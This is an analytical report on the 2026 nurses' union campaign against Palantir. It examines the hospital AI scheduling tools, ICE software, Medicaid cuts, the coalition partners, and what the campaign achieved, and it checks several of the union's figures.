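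ICE reportedly detained one of the nurses' colleagues, who works at Maine Medical Center, at Boston's Logan Airport on July 31, according to MaineHealth (2026). The hospital system, which was then resisting the nurses' demands over Palantir, said it checks that all its workers are allowed to live and work in the country, and it asked Maine's members of Congress for help. Nobody has said that Palantir's software played a part in her arrest.

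Nurses raised the threat to clinical judgement in speeches and interviews. Elizabeth, the Cook County nurse who spoke in Chicago, told Harrison that executives were rushing to use "untested and unregulated technology" in place of clinical judgement. Her sentence matches one in the union's April press release almost word for word, so it is better evidence of the union's position than of what she had seen at work. Natasha Kaur, a nurse in the Kaiser Permanente system, told Gazetteer SF that she and her colleagues worry about AI pulling nurses off shifts to save money.

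The union's fourth reason was money. Brown said that if billionaires control public resources, working people will have less for health care, education and housing.

### Earlier fights over AI at Kaiser

The worry about clinical judgement is the oldest of these. In 2024, hundreds of union nurses demonstrated in San Francisco against Kaiser Permanente, a hospital and insurance group and California's largest private employer. Kaiser had a system that analysed hospital patients' data every hour to flag those getting worse, and estimated that it saved 500 lives a year. According to 404 Media's *Nurses Protest 'Deeply Troubling' Use of AI in Hospitals*, the union argued that such systems give nurses too many alerts, many of them wrong, and miss signs that a nurse would notice, such as the smell of a patient's breath.

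The union said then that it did not oppose new technology. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, a president of its California affiliate, wanted workers and unions to take part in every step of development and to decide "whether and how" hospitals use AI. HCA says its nurses helped create Timpani, which would meet part of her request, but it has not said that the union had any role.

In summer 2024, Kaiser began testing AI that rated the empathy and tone of nurses on its advice lines. Nurses petitioned against it, and the tests ended that November. Kaiser nurses picketed over AI in autumn 2025 and struck for a day in March 2026, according to The Markup's *Kaiser Permanente nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care* (2026). Kaiser said it uses AI with human oversight and puts patient safety first.

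In a 2024 survey by the union, two-thirds of more than 2,000 nurses said their own assessment had at some point differed from a computer's prediction. Nurses who answer a union survey about AI may be more critical of it than most, and the result does not show who was right. But it suggests that members were uneasy about these tools before the campaign against Palantir. At Kaiser, nurses objected to what the tools did during a shift, not to the makers' other clients.

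### The killing of Alex Pretti

Federal agents killed Alex Pretti on January 24, 2026, while he was protesting and observing an immigration operation on a Minneapolis street. The Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's *Blumenthal Statement on Murder of VA Nurse Alex Pretti* confirms that he was an intensive care nurse at the Minneapolis VA Medical Center, a government hospital for veterans. He belonged to the American Federation of Government Employees, not to NNU.

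In its statement on Pretti's death, National Nurses United demanded the immediate abolition of ICE, asked senators to vote against the Homeland Security spending bill, and promised to try to vote out anyone who supported the funding. Its earlier statement, *Union nurses horrified by Minneapolis shooting, demand ICE out of communities*, shows that the union was already calling for immigration agents to leave American communities when an ICE agent shot Renee Good in the same city. Pretti's death made the issue about nurses themselves. "ICE messed with the wrong profession," said Mary Turner, a union president who works in intensive care in the Twin Cities, as Pretti did. The quote appears in the union's *Nation’s largest union of registered nurses to hold week of action*, which announced vigils across the country.

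The union did not mention Palantir in its statement on Pretti's death or in the announcement of the vigils. It made the connection in its release for a February 5 vigil in Palo Alto, in which Walke said Palantir "has blood on their hands".

Pretti's death explains the nurses' anger at immigration enforcement, but little evidence connects Palantir to the killing. Customs and Border Protection agents killed him, according to People's World's *Nurses lead nationwide demands to abolish ICE*, and Turner also blamed the border patrol. Palantir told EFF in March that it had no contract with that agency. The agents also wouldn't have needed an app that finds people's homes to encounter a man on the street. Palantir's software may have helped ICE with other arrests in Minneapolis, and Walke may have meant her remark in that broader sense.

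### From Palo Alto to Portland

The Palo Alto event appears to have been the union's first protest against the company. NNU announced it with two local groups, Silicon Valley Rising Action and Bay Resistance, under the slogan "ICE kills, Palantir profits". 404 Media had revealed ELITE the month before, and the union said new reporting from January confirmed that Palantir's technology powered immigration raids. In the same release, the union also criticised Timpani, the cuts to Medicaid, the defence agreement and the partnership with Israel. It had therefore made almost all of its August argument within two weeks of Pretti's death.

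The campaign moved to electoral politics on March 12, when a handful of nurses and activists gathered outside the Portland office of Susan Collins, Maine's Republican senator, to demand that she give away donations from Palantir. National Nurses United said in *Nurses, constituents demand Collins return donations from Palantir, ICE’s top tech contractor* that she had received more than $105,000. According to Sun Journal (2026), campaign records show a similar total from Palantir executives, but nearly all of it went to a super PAC, an outside group that supports her and that she cannot legally coordinate with. She received a little over $10,000 directly. Jessica Richardson, a nurse at the event, accepted that Collins could not make the group pay the money back, but said the senator could speak out and give away her own campaign funds.

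Collins's spokesperson called the event a "political stunt". The union was backing Graham Platner, a Democrat running for Collins's seat, and two senators who had endorsed him had also received Palantir money. John Costin, one of the activists, urged everyone to return these donations. Collins was still an understandable choice for a protest about public spending because she chairs the Senate committee that approves it.

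The union targeted HCA next, planning to hand out leaflets on April 18 at the Frist Gala in Nashville, a black-tie event at a museum named after the family behind the hospital company. Nurses had protested there for years about cuts to staffing and services, and the union was now adding Palantir to those complaints. Valerie Jean, the HCA nurse from Florida, said HCA's size mattered because it was leading the whole industry into "untested AI rollouts".

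On May 1, Maine's nurses demanded that their own employer, MaineHealth, cancel its Palantir contract, and they launched a petition with the American Friends Service Committee and the Purge Palantir coalition. Andrew Gesler, the Maine Medical Center nurse, called Palantir "one of the most evil corporations on the planet" in National Nurses United's *Registered nurses, allies to demand Maine Health cancel contract with Palantir Technologies*. The union also objected to Palantir's published manifesto, which it read as a plan to militarise American society. Troy Jackson, a candidate for governor whom the state nurses' union had endorsed, joined the event, according to Bangor Daily News.

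A protest in St. Louis followed in June, and the nurses returned to Portland on July 23. On July 13, ICE agents had killed Johan Sebastian Durán Guerrero in Biddeford, where MaineHealth runs a hospital. MaineHealth sent its letter rejecting the nurses' concerns the same day. The union said Palantir's technology had helped enable his killing and that of Lorenzo Salgado Araujo in Texas, according to National Nurses United, but it offered no evidence that agents had used ELITE to find either man. In *Tell MaineHealth to End Its Contract with Palantir*, O'Brien repeated the claim and said the nurses wanted a society based on "care, not cuts and cuffs".

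### What H.R. 1 cut, and the 602 hospitals

The word "cuts" refers mainly to H.R. 1, which became law on July 4, 2025. In its August 27 release, National Nurses United said that the law took more than $1 trillion from Medicaid and Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Public Citizen's *Trump’s Medicaid Cuts Threaten Hundreds of Hospitals with Closure* puts the cuts to Medicaid and a related children's programme at more than $900 billion. Both totals cover about ten years.

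Including Medicare is doubtful. National Nurses United's own *A Preventable Crisis* (2026) explains that H.R. 1 could have triggered about $500 billion in automatic Medicare cuts because it was expected to increase the deficit, but that Congress overrode them.

The claim that more than 600 hospitals are at risk also comes from this July policy brief. The union examined the accounts of 3,911 hospitals and scored each from 0 to −10. A hospital lost three points if it had made an overall loss over five years, one point for each of the latest three years in which it made a loss, two for negative net worth and two if its net worth was falling. The union classed hospitals scoring −7 or lower as financially vulnerable. It found 667 and dropped 65 of them because it lacked data on who paid their bills. The remaining 602 had combined losses of $10.16 billion.

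The score does not include the effects of H.R. 1, and the union acknowledged in the brief that the cuts "did not create the underlying financial vulnerability". It estimated that a 10 to 18 per cent cut in Medicaid funding, a 2 per cent cut in Medicare payments and the end of extra subsidies for private insurance would together add between $5.21 billion and $7.72 billion to the hospitals' losses.

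That estimate is probably too high. Medicare has withheld 2 per cent of its payments to hospitals since 2013, apart from a pause during the pandemic, so their recent accounts should already reflect it. The union also assumed that hospitals would do nothing to reduce their losses, which it called a worst case. Even so, a large fall in Medicaid income would hurt hospitals that are already losing money. Public Citizen's count was smaller, but it still found nearly 450 hospitals at high risk of closing or reducing services.

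### Could detention money cover 12 million children?

According to National Nurses United, Brown said in August that the money spent on ICE detention could pay for the health care of at least 12 million children a year. The union did not show how it calculated that figure, but readers can roughly check it against Medicaid's costs.

Medicaid spends an average of $7,909 a year on each person with full benefits, according to KFF's *A Look at Variation in Medicaid Spending Per Enrollee by Group*. Children make up 35 per cent of these enrollees and account for 15 per cent of the spending, which averages about $3,400 a child ($7,909 × 15 ÷ 35). At that rate, covering 12 million children would cost about $41 billion a year.

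H.R. 1 set aside $45 billion for detention, which ICE can spend until September 2029. The union puts the law's total for ICE at $75 billion. The total for all immigration enforcement is $170 billion, according to National Priorities Project's *Fund Families, Not Cruel Crackdowns* (2026). Spread evenly over four years, these sums would cover very different numbers of children:

| Money in H.R. 1 | Total | Per year | Children covered each year |
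|---|---|---|---|
| ICE detention | $45 billion | $11 billion | 3.3 million |
| All ICE funding | $75 billion | $19 billion | 5.5 million |
| All immigration enforcement | $170 billion | $43 billion | 12.5 million |

Brown's number matches the whole enforcement budget, about a quarter of which is for detention. It would also match the detention money if ICE spent all $45 billion in one year, leaving nothing for the next. ICE also has a regular detention budget, and Congress approved another $70 billion for ICE and other agencies in June 2026. But to reach $41 billion a year, ICE would have to put nearly all of the new money into detention and spend it within about three years.

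The figure may have come from a similar comparison by the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank close to the labour movement. It calculated that the $268.9 billion planned for mass deportations over Trump's second term could instead keep nearly 12 million people on Medicaid for the rest of that term. The comparison covers people of all ages and all deportation spending, so replacing these with "children" and "detention" would produce something like Brown's claim.

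### Did Palantir's contracts cause the health cuts?

Palantir's share of this money is small. If Homeland Security spent the full $1 billion allowed under its February agreement, it would spend an average of $200 million a year, enough to cover about 59,000 children on Medicaid. The Medicaid cuts average more than $90 billion a year, roughly 450 times as much.

The union usually contrasts Palantir's government contracts with the state of the health system. In August, it wrote that the health system faces a dire threat "while" the government awards Palantir billions. Kolhatkar went further when she introduced her interview, saying that health care was being defunded "in order to pay companies like Palantir". There is no evidence for that. ICE ordered ImmigrationOS in April 2025, almost three months before H.R. 1 became law.

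The union has a better case for connecting the health cuts with immigration enforcement as a whole, since Congress approved both in one law, H.R. 1. In January the union said that ICE's $75 billion "was stolen" from Medicaid, Medicare and other social programmes. But the law also contained large tax cuts and added to the deficit, so Congress could have paid for the enforcement without cutting Medicaid. The law shows what its supporters considered more important, which is enough for the union's moral argument, but it does not show that the money cut from health programmes went to ICE.

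Federal austerity also cannot explain why HCA wanted the software. HCA started work on Timpani in 2023, long before the cuts. It made a profit of $6.8 billion in 2025, according to National Nurses United, and Jean said it had "more than enough money" to hire nurses. At least two of HCA's Florida hospitals are among the 602, but HCA could afford to support them.

However, Medicaid cuts could push poorer hospitals towards Palantir. A hospital that loses Medicaid income has more reason to pursue payments that insurers have refused, and MaineHealth uses Palantir's software to do this. The union has said little about this connection, perhaps because it makes the software sound useful.

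### Why not another company?

Palantir is unusual because nurses can object to it both as employees and as opponents of ICE. A company that runs detention centres may be more directly responsible for how ICE treats children, but nurses do not encounter its products at work. Most suppliers of hospital AI make tools that may worry nurses but have no known role in deportation.

The union probably chose Palantir because ICE uses the company's ELITE software specifically to find people it may deport. 404 Media had exposed ELITE just as the union was looking for ways to act against ICE. Working for both hospitals and the government does not explain the choice by itself, because Microsoft does too and the nurses did not march on Microsoft. ICE even sent the Medicaid file to Palantir over Microsoft Teams, but Teams is a general office program. The Medicaid data also made Palantir's work for ICE more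 closely connected to people who work in health care.

The union could also join an existing campaign. Purge Palantir was already tracking politicians' donations, and its member groups opposed the company over immigration, Gaza or surveillance. Joining them gave the union partners and publicity with little effort. The union's August call to action, which the state labour federation published (Texas AFL-CIO, *Austin*, 2026), described Palantir as the corporation "that makes all other evils possible". This is a wild exaggeration, since ICE was deporting people long before it had ELITE, but it does show why Palantir was an attractive target, because people with quite different complaints could all direct them at the same company.

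Immigration enforcement seems to have mattered more than staffing in the union's choice of Palantir. The union calls Palantir's present uses in hospitals "limited applications". It represents more than 10,000 nurses at HCA, and its California affiliate bargains for 25,000 at Kaiser, where AI was already an issue in contract talks. If staffing software had been the main concern, Kaiser would have been the more obvious place for a national campaign. When nurses marched through San Francisco in September, they finished outside ICE's local headquarters.

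The union may also want bargaining leverage, though it has not said so. HCA might find it embarrassing to be linked to Palantir, and the union could use that embarrassment in talks about staffing. It already tries to shame the company in public with the yearly gala protests. But there is no sign that NNU has offered to drop the issue in return for more nurses. It has also pressed MaineHealth just as hard, where the software is not known to affect staffing, so leverage may be a welcome side effect rather than a motive.

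The evidence for an electoral motive is better. In January, the union promised to campaign against politicians who fund ICE, and candidates it supported stood to benefit from its events in Maine. This gave the union another reason to keep Palantir in the news, though it does not mean that the union's objections to the company are insincere.

### Do the broader causes distract from staffing?

A nurse who mainly wants more staff on her shift could reasonably ask how the war in Gaza is relevant. In Asheville, allied groups spoke about Israel's war and about AI replacing workers in general, according to Cardinal & Pine. Each added cause takes some time and press attention that might have gone to staffing. It may also put off members who worry about Timpani but support immigration enforcement, and a union of more than 225,000 people surely has some.

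The union's record at Kaiser strengthens the objection. Its California affiliate stopped a trial that would have used cameras to replace the staff who sit with confused patients, according to The Markup, and the test of the tone-rating tool ended after the nurses' petition. In both disputes, nurses asked for something specific that a manager could grant. HCA cannot end a war or abolish ICE, and a hospital executive can more easily dismiss a demand about Palantir as politics when nurses combine it with those aims.

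The union says these issues are all part of patient care. Turner said nurses would fight for patients "at the bedside" and "in the streets", and the union called immigration agencies a "dire public health threat" after Pretti's death. This is a good reason for nurses to oppose raids that frighten patients away from treatment. It is a less convincing reason to combine that fight with the one over rosters, because safe nurse-to-patient ratios would be just as necessary if Palantir had never worked for ICE.

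But the union has kept working on narrower issues. Kaiser nurses struck over AI in the same month as the protest at Collins's office. In July the union was also running a separate tour about threatened hospitals, with stops in California, Minneapolis and Kalamazoo, Michigan, according to National Nurses United's *Federal cuts threaten 600 financially vulnerable hospitals nationwide*. The broader causes also brought attention that a dispute over scheduling software would have been unlikely to get. Few people outside HCA's hospitals had reason to know what Timpani was, but local reporters in Asheville and Austin explained it to their readers because nurses had blocked a street with baby shoes.

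## The unions and community groups that joined

With its account of the August 27 protests, National Nurses United published statements from five national organisations that had joined the nurses. These organisations campaign against war, deportations or Israel's treatment of Palestinians, and none works mainly on health care. Each had its own reasons for opposing Palantir, as did the unions and community groups that joined local protests.

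### What each ally opposes

The American Friends Service Committee (AFSC), the Quaker group that tracks Palantir's contracts, objects to the company as a whole. Its explainer *What is Palantir?* calls Palantir "a weapons company disguised as a software start-up". That description fits Maven, the military targeting system, much better than it fits a tool for appealing insurance denials. But if the company itself is the problem, it hardly matters how a particular hospital uses the software. Kenny Morris, an AFSC campaign strategist, therefore wants Palantir out of hospitals, utilities, investments and government.

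Mijente, a Latino organising group, campaigns against deportation. Cathy Carrillo, one of its organisers, argued that Palantir is central both to the harm done to immigrants and to an attempt to spread surveillance and AI into every other part of life. María Asunción Bilbao of AFSC raised a similar concern at a Florida protest covered in Caplin News' *Protests follow Palantir into South Florida*. Once the government has finished with immigrants, she asked, "what's stopping them from looking at other communities?" The Maine court filings about dossiers on people who watched ICE operations are the kind of evidence that would support this argument.

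Jewish Voice for Peace and the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights object mainly to Palantir's partnership with Israel, and much of their argument is about complicity. At a Seattle protest in July 2025, Peter Lippman of Jewish Voice for Peace said his Jewish upbringing had taught him to oppose injustice, especially injustice done in his name. He was outraged that Washington State had invested public money in Palantir, according to Davis Vanguard's *Protests Target Palantir’s and Thiel’s Role in ICE Deportations and Military Targeting* (2025). A nurse whose employer pays Palantir could make the same argument.

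CodePink, a women-led antiwar group, went furthest in linking the causes. Its Washington organiser, Olivia DiNucci, said Palantir profits from deportations, war and for-profit health care, so campaigners for Medicare for All (public health insurance for everyone) should oppose it alongside campaigners for Gaza.

The unions mostly talked about working people and public money. April Ma, the UE member who spoke at the Washington rally, complained that the country puts imprisonment and "mass surveillance of the working class" ahead of patients. Activists told Vorkul that the Service Employees International Union, which represents many health care workers, has also started a campaign against Palantir.

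### From No Tech for ICE to Purge Palantir

The organisers of Purge Palantir trace it to No Tech for ICE, a campaign that immigrant rights activists launched in 2018. Jacinta Gonzalez, now at the activist group MediaJustice, described how that campaign began in *How to Purge Palantir*, an April 2026 podcast from The Nerd Reich. She said that during Trump's first term, immigrants called to ask how ICE knew where they lived and worked and what car they drove. The activists thought local police could not have supplied all of this, so they began looking into ICE's contractors.

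Their report, *Who's Behind ICE?*, covered Palantir, the cloud storage provider Amazon, and the data sellers Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis. The later campaign focused on Palantir, partly because the company had dropped its claim that it did not work with ICE's deportation branch.

Protests against Palantir multiplied in 2025. Planet Over Profit, a climate group, occupied the lobby of Thiel Capital in June and blocked the entrances to Palantir's New York offices. On July 14, activists in five cities held a day of action called Purge Palantir. About 200 people stopped traffic in Palo Alto, and roughly 100 from Jewish Voice for Peace filled the lobby of Palantir's building in Seattle. Police in New York arrested four of about 60 protesters, according to Truthout's *Organizers Are Demanding Palantir Drop Contracts With ICE and Israeli Military*. In Washington, organisers accused Palantir's security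 guards of assaulting seven people.

Five weeks later, Our Revolution (2025), a political group that grew out of Bernie Sanders's 2016 presidential campaign, announced a "Stop Palantir" weekend in ten cities. Planet Over Profit was again a partner. Protesters in San Francisco marched on Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, a year before nurses in Austin marched on Joe Lonsdale's firm. Adriana Martinez, an East Oakland tenant and member of a California community group, said her neighbours were afraid to go to work or even do their laundry, according to Davis Vanguard's *Bay Area Residents Protest Palantir and Peter Thiel’s Influence*.

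Published accounts of these 2025 protests mention deportation, Gaza, policing and the wealth of Palantir's founders, but no demand that hospitals drop the company. The nurses, who first protested in February 2026, added hospitals' use of Palantir to a campaign that already had a name and slogans. A Seattle banner in 2025 read "First Palantir Tracks, then ICE attacks", and a truck at the front of the nurses' San Francisco march in September 2026 carried nearly the same words.

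### What the nurses added

João Paulo Connolly of Working Partnerships USA, another Purge Palantir organiser, was already using the nurses' case in April. On the podcast with Jacinta Gonzalez, he used hospital scheduling as an example for an imagined listener who is not an immigrant and thinks ICE is not her concern. He said nurses were "really feeling the pain" of Timpani, a stronger claim than the union's staffing evidence supports. But the example let him appeal to people the immigration argument had not reached.

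The nurses also work for Palantir's customers. Earlier protesters could block the doors of a Palantir office, but they had no standing with the organisations that buy its software. Nurses at Maine Medical Center can question MaineHealth as its employees, and they launched their petition to it with AFSC and Purge Palantir. Connolly suggested that unions also negotiate contracts that keep Palantir out of their workplaces. The campaign could enforce such a clause, but only in hospitals where the nurses' union is strong enough to win one.

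Cathy Kennedy's remark that everyone trusts a nurse suggests that nurses also brought public trust to the campaign. People who would ignore an antiwar group may listen to a nurse. But nurses have earned that trust by caring for patients, and it is a poor guide to whether they are right about a defence contract.

The union could also bring far more people. Michelle Gutierrez Vo, president of its California affiliate, estimated that 1,500 people joined the September march, almost everyone at the affiliate's annual convention, while Gazetteer SF reported "hundreds". If her estimate is right, the march was several times the size of any single protest on the July 2025 day of action. It helped that the marchers were already together in a nearby hotel.

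### Chicago

Chicago's nurses and teachers were protesting together before August. On July 15, nurses went to the home of Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat. They wanted him to give immigrant rights groups the more than $14,000 he had received from Palantir executives, according to National Nurses United's *Nurses, constituents demand Sen. Durbin return donations from Palantir*. Maria Heavener, an elementary school teacher and member of the Chicago Teachers Union, spoke about the tear gas and arrests during Midway Blitz, an immigration operation in the city, and said that Palantir's billions buy politicians and help privatise schools.

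The teachers' union sent its recording secretary, Vicky Kurzydlo, to the August rally outside the county pension fund. She told Harrison that teachers and nurses should unite because both look after people, and that pension money could pay for education and health care. Pastor Worthington, of the religious labour group Arise, said his faith required him to oppose dehumanisation in the United States and in Palestine.

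Theo Clifford, who leads the UE local for Northwestern University's graduate workers, said a deal the university signed with the federal government in 2025 had "tightened the noose of surveillance" on foreign graduate students. Nearly a third of the workers his local represents are not US citizens. In the remarks that UE published, Clifford did not connect the deal with Palantir. His members and the nurses' immigrant patients have a similar fear of the government, but his dispute may have nothing to do with Palantir's software.

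At the rally, Husam Marajda of the Palestinian Community Network said that the state pension board had tripled its investment in Palantir since 2025, and invited the crowd to demonstrate there on September 28. His group had already been protesting at the board's quarterly meetings for two years. Close to 100 people came in September, according to *Illinois pension board hit with protest demanding divestment* (Lamkin, 2026). They also objected to Motorola, which sells walkie-talkies to the Israeli military, and to Israeli bonds. Lamkin, an activist himself, named four other organisations that attended but did not name the nurses' union.

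The Chicago coalition was loose. Its members spoke at one another's events and agreed about Palantir, but each kept its own main target. They came closest to a shared local demand on pension money, but the nurses focused on the county's fund and Marajda on the state's.

### Asheville and the politicians

The Asheville coalition included more local labour groups and was more clearly connected to one hospital. According to Cardinal & Pine, the nurses' allies included the area's central labour council, the Southern Workers Assembly and the state branch of the A. Philip Randolph Institute, an organisation of Black trade unionists. Just Economics, the Center for Progressive Reform, Patients Union and Jewish Voice for Peace also took part.

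The reporter did not record which group raised which concern. Jewish Voice for Peace presumably spoke about Gaza, and the labour groups had the most obvious reason to worry about AI replacing workers. Job losses are closer to the nurses' complaint than war is, but they are a different problem, because a schedule Timpani recommends can leave a nurse with too many patients even if she keeps her job.

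Greg Casar, the Austin congressman, and Jeffrey Burroughs, a candidate in Asheville, are the only politicians whom published reports place at the August protests. Casar talked about jobs and billionaires, and Burroughs talked about unreasonable searches. Neither focused on staffing. In Chicago, politicians were more often targets of the protests than participants. Protesters at the September pension meeting had hoped to confront the state treasurer, Michael Frerichs, but he did not appear.

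### One company as a common target

The idea that Palantir unites separate movements is older than the nurses' involvement. Michael Grant, a teacher who helped organise the 2025 protest in Seattle, told Truthout that "targets like Palantir connect movement struggles across issues". DiNucci made the same point in August 2026 when she called the company a "common enemy".

Each movement is too small to do much on its own to Palantir, but the company sells similar software to hospitals, armies and immigration agents. If any customer leaves for any reason, Palantir loses money and standing. Every group in the coalition can count that as progress, even if they disagree about which of its contracts is worst.

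Palantir's offices were also easy for protesters to reach. Denver activists had been protesting against the weapons maker Lockheed Martin, whose site was outside the city on federal land, but Palantir rented offices downtown. From April 2025, the activists held at least 28 protests and disruptions over 44 weeks, according to City Journal, a magazine hostile to the campaign.

The campaign's weakness is that pressure on hospitals may not change what Palantir does for other customers. Health care brought in only about 7 per cent of its revenue in 2024, so losing every hospital would not force it to give up its work for ICE. The activists Vorkul interviewed accepted that there is little room to affect its federal business under Trump. A hospital's departure could still hurt Palantir's reputation and make other customers nervous, which is probably the most the nurses' allies can expect.

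The groups also want different things from a hospital that agrees to act. Suppose HCA replaced Timpani with another company's scheduling tool and gave it the same staffing targets. Palantir would lose a customer, as Mijente and Jewish Voice for Peace want, but the nurses would get the same rosters. If HCA instead kept Timpani and promised one nurse for every four patients, the nurses would gain a great deal, but their allies would gain nothing because Palantir would keep HCA as a customer.

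A change of supplier might not help immigrants much either. Connolly cited the similar tools other companies sell as a sign of Palantir's weakness. But if Palantir is easy to replace, ICE can replace it too. Jacinta Gonzalez acknowledged that replacing Palantir with another company would leave "a very similar issue". She sees the campaign as part of a larger fight against authoritarianism. Connolly and the nurses' union want to abolish ICE altogether. The union's petition on Medicare4All also calls for an end to the American-funded war in Gaza and for money to go to health care instead of warfare.

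The allies said little about hospitals, and on staffing they gave the nurses support but no additional evidence. Of the five national speakers, Morris, Dani Noble of Jewish Voice for Peace and fatima mohammadi of the US Campaign for Palestinian Rights said that Palantir should be out of hospitals. On health care, DiNucci mentioned only the for-profit system, and Carrillo said nothing. Only mohammadi described a harm from the hospital software, saying that it puts patient care "in the hands of a machine". That overstates the software's role, because managers can rewrite its schedules.

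Other groups in the movement have different demands and targets. In February 2026, Make the Road New Jersey, an immigrant rights group, planned a protest to press Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, to give away $13,600 in donations from Palantir employees. The group demanded that politicians refuse the company's money, according to *Immigrant rights group targets N.J. Democrats over campaign cash from Palantir* (Janoski, 2026). Gottheimer could agree to that without any hospital changing its software.

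### What a broad coalition gains and risks

Sharing research saves the groups work. AFSC maps Palantir's customers, and Purge Palantir runs a database of political donations called the Palantir Payroll, which the nurses used against Durbin. But sharing can also spread mistakes. As Janoski noted, the database does not show who gave each donation or when. Its figure of about $105,000 for Susan Collins, the Maine senator, is probably the source of the nurses' overstated claim about her. Make the Road used the figure of $2.5 billion in federal contracts six months before the nurses repeated it in August. When several organisations cite the same number, it can look better confirmed than it is.

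Joining a coalition can also expose a group to criticism of its partners. City Journal, published by the free-market Manhattan Institute, portrays the movement against Palantir as a far-left strategy that threatens national security, and suggests that the Justice Department consider a coordinated response. Its evidence is mostly about the Anti-War Action Network, which it connects to the Freedom Road Socialist Organization. It does not discuss the nurses, but it names Mijente and Jewish Voice for Peace as partners in a Florida protest, and both groups also supported the nurses in August. A hospital could use that thin connection to discredit the union. City Journal's account also doesn't explain why nurses joined. They had been fighting hospital AI for years and were angry about Alex Pretti's death.

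Organisers say their cause appeals to conservatives who dislike surveillance. Connolly called it "very much a bipartisan fight", and Vorkul's interviewees mentioned Republican candidates in Florida who have criticised Palantir. That appeal is plausible, but no Republican or conservative group appears in the published reports of the nurses' August protests. A conservative who fears government databases may not want to march with people calling for the abolition of ICE, so adding causes can bring in more organisations while narrowing the coalition's political range.

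No nurse or union member appears to have objected publicly to the wider causes. Natasha Kaur, the Kaiser nurse who marched in San Francisco, said that most nurses she knows want Palantir out, but someone at the front of a march probably knows many people who agree with her. Reporters mainly interviewed people who had come to protest, and a member who disagreed would have had little reason to quarrel publicly with her union. The lack of public objections is therefore weak evidence of how the other 200,000 or so members feel.

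The best-known recent challenge to the union's leaders came from members active on Gaza. In 2024, a group called Shift Change ran candidates for the union's Council of Presidents. They discussed their organising in solidarity with Palestinians on Global Player's podcast *Against the War, For the Union*. Their campaign came well before the protests against Palantir, but it shows that some of the pressure on the leadership came from nurses who wanted their union to take up the issue of the war.

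## What the campaign demanded and what it obtained

The nurses wanted hospitals to end their contracts with Palantir, politicians to give up its money and stop buying its software, and pension funds to sell its shares. National Nurses United's national petition, *Demand hospitals and elected officials cut ties with tech giant Palantir*, does not include the pension fund demand, which came mainly from Chicago. By early December 2026, campaigners could point to one American hospital system that had dropped Palantir, a handful of members of Congress who had rejected donations and a large Dutch pension fund that had sold its shares. All of this happened months before the August protests, and no hospital, politician or fund is known to have met any of these demands since.

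### New York's public hospitals

New York City Health and Hospitals is a public corporation run by its president, Mitchell Katz. The mayor cannot simply order it to cancel a contract but has considerable influence, partly by appointing its board. The Intercept revealed the Palantir contract on February 15, 2026. One nurse told the reporter, "I don't want anything having to do with Palantir in my hospital", and said no elected leader who claimed to represent nurses should want it either.

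The hospitals dropped the contract in March, within about six weeks of the story. It had cost them nearly $4 million since 2023.

The American Friends Service Committee (2026) wrote in its factsheet that this happened "following organizer pressure", which is accurate about the order of events but doesn't establish whether the pressure caused it. O'Brien, writing for Maine's labour federation, went further and said that Purge Palantir had "successfully pushed" for it. Both accounts come from the campaign's side, so a statement from the hospitals giving the same reason would be much stronger evidence.

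The timing suggests that the campaign influenced the hospitals' decision not to keep the contract. Without AFSC's records request, few New Yorkers would have known the contract existed. But Palantir's chief executive had often criticised the city's new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, a democratic socialist, so the company already had little support at City Hall. The hospitals may also have had business reasons, since software that looks for missed charges is easier to replace than a system that runs the wards. The campaign probably made the contract harder to keep, but the hospitals might have dropped it anyway.

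AFSC and Purge Palantir deserve more of the credit than National Nurses United, which had held its first protest against the company only weeks earlier. The contract was also small. Even if the hospitals had paid the full $4 million in one year, that would have been about 2 per cent of Palantir's 2024 health care revenue.

### MaineHealth's refusal

MaineHealth is a private non-profit, so the power to cancel its contract lies with its management and board rather than with a mayor or governor. In *Tell MaineHealth*, National Nurses United asks supporters to write to management, the board and Andy Mueller, the chief executive.

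They have not agreed, and MaineHealth has announced no change of course since August. But the nurses did get a partial explanation of the contract they wanted cancelled. MaineHealth's July statement on what the software was for opens by mentioning the union's rally the next day. This is the clearest case of the nurses' own protests influencing a hospital.

The explanation also made the contract easier to defend, because cancelling it would require the board to find another way to challenge insurance denials or tell some patients that their appeals would take longer. MaineHealth added that it is "continuously evaluating the available products", which would let it switch suppliers later without admitting that the nurses had persuaded it.

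### From San Francisco to Tampa

The union's next big protest after August was in San Francisco on September 30. According to Gazetteer SF, the marchers, 1,500 by the union's estimate, left their convention hotel at about 2 p.m. with a police escort, walked down Market and Sansome Streets and finished at the ICE office at 630 Sansome.

The marchers demanded that their hospitals cut ties with Palantir immediately. ICE cannot grant that demand, and nurses who did not know whether their hospital used the software could not have asked a manager to cancel a particular contract. The march was probably the union's most impressive display so far of how many nurses oppose Palantir. It was less useful for pressuring any one hospital, and no hospital is known to have changed its plans because of it.

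The union turned to HCA in December. Nurses from HCA hospitals around the country planned to protest in Tampa on December 2 to demand that the company end its contracts with Palantir, according to WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026). Their complaint, according to the headline, was staffing cuts. By December 4, the union had published *Programmed to Understaff*, a 13-page report listed by Targeted News Service. In the subtitle, the union accuses HCA of using Palantir's AI "to Power a Staffing Crisis".

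This was a change from August, when none of the known protest sites was a hospital and most of the props were about detained children. The union was now confronting an employer about working conditions, which HCA can change. National Nurses United represents nurses at HCA hospitals in seven states, which gives it some influence with the company. But HCA is a much harder target than New York's hospitals were, because dropping Palantir could mean replacing or rebuilding Timpani, which most HCA hospitals now use.

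HCA had not given up the contracts by the time of the Tampa protest, and its last detailed reply to the nurses was in Asheville in the summer.

### Politicians who refused the money

Returning a donation is the easiest of these demands to meet, because a politician can do it alone and immediately. Federal law bars companies from giving directly to candidates for Congress, so the disputed money came from Palantir's executives and employees.

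O'Brien names five Democrats in Congress who have "publicly rejected" contributions from Palantir: Representatives Raja Krishnamoorthi, Ro Khanna, Jason Crow and Pat Ryan, and Senator John Hickenlooper. O'Brien does not say how much any of them had received, when they rejected it, or whether they gave back old donations or only promised to refuse new ones. This is an ally's unchecked list of public promises. Each name could be checked against campaign finance reports, which would show refunds and most gifts to charity.

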